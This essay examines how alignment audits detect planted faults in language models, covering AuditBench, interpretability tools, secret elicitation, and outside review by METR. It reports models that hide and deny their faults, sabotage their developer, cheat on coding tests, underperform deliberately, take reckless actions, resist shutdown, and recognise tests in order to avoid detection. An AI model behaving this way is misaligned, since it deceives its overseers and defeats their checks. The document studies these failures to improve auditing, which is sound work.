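The lead of the tools that ignored internals is also less impressive than it looks. Continuing raw text found the fault in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had trained on documents. The overall figure was 58%, so the other two groups must have averaged about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may well reproduce them when an auditor asks it to continue a document. Similarly, when an auditor had the model that was too kind to Anthropic's researchers write the user's side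 of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the auditor the clue it needed in 29 of 32 runs, while no internal tool helped. Both tools work partly by getting a model to repeat its training material, which might not exist for a fault that arose in some other way.

Nothing worked well on the hardest group of models, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

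AuditBench also can't show how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model, because every model in it has a planted fault. If an agent makes ten guesses about what is wrong with a faultless model, all ten will be false positives. Steering models towards honesty also often produced confessions of misalignment they didn't have.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include harmless models when they tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false alarm rate as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The sabotaging models were also easier to catch than AuditBench's models because they had not been trained to conceal their behavior. Treutlein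 and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging Anthropic.

### From a clue to a finding

Internal tools look more useful when the auditor doesn't have to conduct an investigation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. For example, one model gave health advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller model acted as auditor, guessing the secret from a conversation and the output of one tool.

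The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped the auditor in most settings when the model was using its secret in an ordinary conversation. The same tools generally didn't help when applied to a model without the secret, so they were detecting it in the activations. They helped less when the auditor had asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. An auditor should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret before examining its activations.

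Even here, the cruder method of forcing the model to begin its answer with words like "My secret is" did better, revealing the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model. For the third, whose secret was a single word, no method worked well on direct questions.

A tool that gives good clues may still not help an auditor who has to decide when to use it and what the clues mean. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The auditing agent never asked the model to continue raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it could. Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's transcripts picked up suspicions from them, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself, and asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without the transcripts.

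Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a clue to the cheating. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Similarly, the clinicians saw patches on the wrong part of an X-ray and still followed the biased model.

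Sometimes a clue was enough to expose a model's bias. With one model that argued against regulating AI, conversation alone exposed the bias in one of 16 runs, and adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. But the activation oracle raised it to 14, and two of the tools that didn't use the model's internals raised it to 15. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the result may show the sparse autoencoder at its best. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to narrow the gap. Until then, developers can only tell whether a tool improves audits by running audits with and without it.

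### How planted faults differ from natural ones

The faults in these games come from a short burst of extra training on one subject. AuditBench and the study of secret knowledge both cite Minder and colleagues, who found that such training leaves easy-to-read traces in a model's activations. In an earlier draft of the secret knowledge study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, and internal tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. When they added at least ten times as much unrelated material, the advantage disappeared. A fault that develops gradually over months of training might leave fainter traces, so planted faults probably make internal tools look better than they are.

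In another respect, the games favour tools that ignore internals. AuditBench's models deny their faults but still display them, as the researchers confirmed. The argument for looking inside is strongest for a model that behaves well whenever it might be under observation, and AuditBench contains no such model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one game that comes closer, in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) had auditors look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Access to the models' behaviour alone was not enough to identify them, but that doesn't show that access to internals would have been.

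The tools that did best on Llama 3.3, an older model, may not do best on newer ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, methods that read only text will miss more.

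*Balancing rigor and utility*, a response to Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, objects that the approach gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the goal behind it. Finding planted faults is one such proxy task. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend planting the faults in different ways, because nobody knows which way produces faults most like those of future models. Their results support this advice, since a benchmark made only of models trained on documents would have made several tools look far better than they did on the other models.

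### Internal evidence before release

Developers now use evidence from a model's internals in deciding whether it is safe to release. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 was an early case, and internal evidence also affected Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic qualified one of its results because the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. When researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, so behavioural tests alone would have made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

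Internal evidence can also change how developers interpret a known incident. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, possibly because it misunderstood what the task allowed. According to Anthropic, natural language autoencoders showed that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. If so, the cheating was deliberate, and a developer would respond to it differently than to a misunderstanding. But the autoencoders' descriptions can include invented claims, so the finding needs support from another method before developers can rely on it much.

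Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 provides similar evidence. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, explaining the rules more clearly might not help much, whereas a clearer prompt was enough to stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown.

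Internal evidence has not removed the uncertainty about tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. The argument rests partly on audits, but also on how earlier models behaved and how Anthropic trained the current ones. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

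*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic did underestimate this for Opus 4.8. It also points out that most of the models Anthropic used as evaluators belong to the same family as the model they were evaluating, so they may agree because they share assumptions. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models too, and the autoencoders start as copies of the model under study, so looking inside a model with these tools doesn't necessarily provide an independent check.

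Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted much of its effort to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. One reason for Anthropic's shift was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems did things their developers did not want, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey's team also wants to explain the causes to the public.

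### What the public has to go on

Few people will ever see a model's activations, and those outside the company generally can't run the audit. They can use the model and read what others report about it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, which considers how outsiders could tell whether models follow their developers' stated rules, explains why that is not enough. Users may not notice when a model manipulates them, and tests designed to a tight deadline may miss what happens in very long conversations. So the public has to rely on the few people who understand the model better. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this is extrinsic trust based on an expert's word.

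Public trust in a model based on an audit can be warranted, but it depends on the auditors as well as the model. For that trust to stay warranted if the model got worse, the auditors would have to notice and be free to say so, and the public would have to hear them and trust the model less. Auditing games test only whether the auditors notice.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, on varying terms. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.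 METR had closer access to the company for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how much AI is speeding up research, not what goes on inside models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

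The right to say whether a redaction affected the conclusions matters because redaction can make a favourable review less reliable. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10% chance a model has a serious fault, and that auditors detect 80% of faulty models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. After a favourable review, the chance of a fault is about 2%. If the company can block reviews but not alter them, the chance after a published favourable review is still about 2%, although readers can't tell what a missing review concluded. But if the company could redact half of the unfavourable reviews so that they looked favourable, the chance of a fault after a favourable review would be about 6%. Readers who know whether a redaction affected the conclusions can tell whether a review was favourable before it was redacted.

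Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR can't provide a real check under any terms like these. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss the regulator that places supervisors inside it, an arrangement to which Amodei had compared Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators.

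METR's openness about its ties and about redactions helps readers judge how much to rely on its review, but it doesn't address the company's authority over the evaluator. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to continue has a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks for that, and readers can't see the effect in the finished review.

People outside a company could have better grounds for trust if its auditors had a public track record. An outside body could plant faults in some copies of a model, leave other copies alone, and mix them all in with the models that the company's auditors examine before release. It could then publish how many faults the auditors found and how many sound models they wrongly flagged. Anyone could use those two numbers without understanding sparse autoencoders. Running the audits with and without access to the models' internals would also show whether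 the tools that need that access are worth including. The faults would have to vary, and ordinary tests would have to miss some of them, or auditors could earn a good record by finding only the easy ones. Treutlein and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment with three saboteurs and two harmless models, but Anthropic both planted the saboteurs and ran the audit.
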